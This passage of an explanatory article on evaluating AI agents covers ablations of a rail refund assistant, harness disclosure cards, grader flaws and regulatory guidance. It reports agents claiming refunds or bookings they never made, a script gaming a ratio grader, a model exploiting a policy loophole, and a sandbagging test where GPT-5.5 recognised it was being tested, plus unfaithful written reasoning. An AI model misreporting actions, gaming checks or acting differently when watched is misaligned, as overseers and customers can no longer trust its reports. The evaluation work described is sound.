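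| Neither | 50% | Without the policy, the critique adds only 2 points |
| Correct policy passage pasted in | 92% | Search failures cost the full system 8 points |
| Second draft instead of a critique | 74% | An extra draft adds 4 of the critique's 14 points |

In the last condition, the model writes two drafts, using about as many tokens as the critique and revision would, and then picks one. This separates the value of the critique from the value of extra computation.

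The search and the critique help more together than their separate gains would suggest. Adding only the search to the bare model gains 20 points and adding only the critique gains 2, for a total of 22, but adding both gains 34. Removing only the search from the full system loses 32 points and removing only the critique loses 14, for a total of 46, which is more than the two contribute together. The critique helps much more when the policy is available because the model then has something to check the draft against. It contributes 2 points without the search and 14 with it, and the company needs the second figure because it plans to keep the search.

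Parts of a system can overlap. If two checks catch the same mistakes, removing either one alone changes nothing, so an evaluator who removes only one at a time might conclude that neither is needed. Removing both at once would show that the system needs at least one of them.

Removing the refund tool would reveal very little, because the assistant couldn't pay any refund without it. The evaluator can make the tool fail instead, for example by having it pay the money and then return a timeout error. An assistant that simply tries again will pay the customer twice.

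With 200 cases, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 8 to 10 points either way if each condition ran once and the results were independent. Using the same cases in every condition and repeating each run should narrow the margin, but the 2-point difference could still easily be due to chance.

To explain the differences, the evaluator needs a log of each conversation. It should include the retrieved passages, the draft, the critique, the revision, every tool call and its result, the message to the customer, and any safeguard that fired. It should also record the date, the versions of the model, prompt and policy documents, the tokens used, the time taken and the cost. The evaluator can then compare drafts with revisions and count repaired and spoiled decisions separately.

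These conditions test the assistant in a copy of the company's system. The evaluator still has to run some cases through the real app, using test accounts and refunds that the company can reverse, because the app may have safeguards or settings that the copy lacks.

The average score also doesn't show how consistent the assistant is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do. The first is useful for estimating what a model could do, and the second for a product that customers rely on. If the assistant had an 84% chance of handling each case correctly, it would get a given case right three times in a row 59% of the time. If it always got the same 84% of cases right and always failed the rest, it would get 84% of cases right three times in a row. The company could deal with consistent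 failures by sending those types of case to staff. Unpredictable failures would be harder to manage, since any case might go wrong. The company would need the results for each case to tell which pattern it has.

### What the agent said and what happened

An agent can report an action it never took. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer it has booked a flight, but the real outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The Singapore guidance recommends measuring how well an agent's claims match its actions.

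For the refund agent, the evaluator can compare the reply and the database in each of the full system's 1,000 conversations.

| | Database correct | Database wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reply gives the correct outcome | 820 | 60 |
| Reply gives a wrong outcome | 20 | 100 |

A grader that read only the replies would score the assistant at 88%, and one that checked only the database would score it at 84%. The reply and the database are both right in 82% of conversations. The 60 conversations with a good reply and a wrong database matter most, because those customers might be waiting for money that nobody has sent. In the 20 conversations with a bad reply and a correct database, a customer might complain that a refund is missing when the company has already paid it, and staff might pay it again.

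A program can check the database, but judging the replies may take a model or a person. NAAIMES advises evaluators to validate an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample.

Checking only the database also has a weakness, because an assistant that never replied would pass the 60 of 200 cases in which nothing should change and score 30%. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports this problem in τ-bench, the customer-service test, which counted empty responses as successes. Testing a program that does nothing is a quick way to find such faults.

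A test can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy and gave the user a better result than the expected one. Whether this should count as a success depends on whose interests the agent is supposed to serve, and an airline might well want to know about the loophole before its customers do.

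### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a *Harness Card*, which describes the harness in seven layers. The right-hand column shows what the rail company might write.

| Layer | What the card describes | Rail assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Execution | Where the agent runs, and its step and time limits | Copy of the booking system; 20 steps |
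| Tools | The tools, their descriptions and their error messages | Policy search, booking lookup, refund tool |
| Context | Size limit, retrieval and memory | Two policy passages; no memory of earlier conversations |
| Scheduling | The order of steps, and rules for retrying or escalating | Draft, critique, revision; no automatic second payment |
| Observability | What the harness records | Drafts, critiques and all tool calls |
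| Verification | Checks on the output | A program checks that the amounts add up |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | Staff approve refunds above £100 |

The card is meant to disclose configurations, not standardize them. A reader can compare two cards to see how the harnesses differ, but can't tell which differences caused a gap in scores. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop a company from choosing the harness that makes its model look better.

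OpenAI's playbook covers the test as well as the harness. It asks evaluators to state the claim they are testing, the model's reasoning setting, the safeguards and the full budget, including retries. It also asks how they checked for problems such as refusals, leaked answers and faulty tasks, and how any confirmed cases affected the score. The two proposals work well together, because a complete description of a harness is little help if readers don't know whether the test was meant to measure typical or best performance.

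Hugging Face's November 2026 guide, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), also covers the quality of the test itself. It warns that an evaluation is harder for others to check or extend if its methods, code and data are private. According to PyTorchKR's summary, the guide rebuilds a public task in eight steps. In this task, the agent has to fit curves to the peaks in measurements of graphene, a form of carbon, and calculate a ratio that indicates defects.

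A script written for the guide skipped the fitting and read off the height of each peak. It got the expected ratio in all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The guide therefore adds a check on the fitted values of each peak.

The traces changed the interpretation of a low score in the same test. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 of its 24 runs, 11 of them because it produced no results file. Of the 13 runs with a file, 11 were correct, so the model succeeded in 46% of all runs but in 85% of those where it submitted results. A developer who saw only the first figure might try to improve the model's physics, when the more urgent problem was getting it to save its work. The test used only eight synthetic measurements, so the percentages are rough.

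The guide also has a six-item checklist to use before publishing an evaluation, and a table of what to publish and what to protect. The table lists the tasks, environment, verifier, traces and results separately, so an evaluator who has to keep the answers secret doesn't have to keep everything else secret.

### Models and systems in official guidance

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. Its recitals describe a model as an essential component that becomes an AI system only with further parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate those models, while the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply to systems.

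This leaves a gap in testing requirements for products like the refund agent. The developer may have to test the model, but the Act probably doesn't require anyone to test the rail company's combination of model, search, critique and refund tool, because refunds aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

The line is also less clear in practice than in law, because nobody can test an agent's abilities without some harness. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that test results should carry over to real conditions. A developer can hardly show that without considering the harnesses in which people will use the model.

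US standards guidance is voluntary. The main document on this subject is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency, and the NAAIMES guidance builds on that draft. Both advise evaluators to settle the purpose of a test first and then design it with comparability, realism and cost in mind. The NAAIMES guidance covers only automated tests of models. For agents, it refers readers to the NIST draft and other sources, because harness design, reliability and isolation from live systems raise further problems. The Singapore guidance covers part of what NAAIMES leaves out by addressing complete systems, but it says that results from different deployments are hard to compare and that shared reporting standards don't exist yet.

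### Is the split artificial?

People use scores to rank models, and Zhang and colleagues argue that such a ranking is uninformative if the models' harnesses differ in ways nobody has disclosed. They accept that a deployed agent is always a model in a harness, and that in deployment it can seem meaningless to ask how much of the agent's performance comes from each.

The reply works for specific comparisons. If the rail company changes only the model, the difference in refund errors is a real quantity that the company can measure and act on. The objection is stronger against the idea that a model has one true level of ability, independent of any harness. Averaging over several harnesses doesn't remove the problem, because the average depends on which harnesses the evaluator chose. Zhang and colleagues list this as an open question, since there is no accepted way to measure how different two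 harnesses are or to draw a representative sample of them. A claim about "the model" should therefore name the harnesses used to test it.

### Trade secrets

Companies have reasons to keep parts of a harness private. A carefully developed prompt may be commercially valuable, and a detailed account of a safeguard could help someone get around it. OpenAI makes its own list of disclosures subject to security and confidentiality concerns.

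Companies tend to withhold more than these reasons justify. Publishing the date of a test, the step limit, the number of attempts or whether web search was on would give competitors very little, and each of these can change a score. For the sensitive parts, a company can give an outside evaluator access under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI says it has provided reasoning traces to METR and to Apollo Research, another evaluator, since GPT-5. A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its full configuration, which would let others confirm that two tests used the same configuration without revealing its contents. With private access, the public still has to rely on the evaluator's judgment, so it is a weaker substitute for publication when the evaluator depends on the company for money or future access.

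### Can evaluators trust the traces?

A model's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its answer. For example, models sometimes use a hint in a question to reach an answer without mentioning the hint in their written reasoning.

Written reasoning can still provide useful evidence. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by indicating that high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control runs. Without the written reasoning, the correct answers would have looked more reassuring than they were. Reasoning without such signs would be weaker evidence, because a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

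The harness can record much of a trace without relying on the model's account of what it did, as long as the agent can't alter the log. This includes which passages the search returned, which program the model called and what changed in the database. An ablation doesn't need the model's written reasoning either. If the refund agent makes more wrong payments when the harness skips the critique, the critique was preventing some of them.
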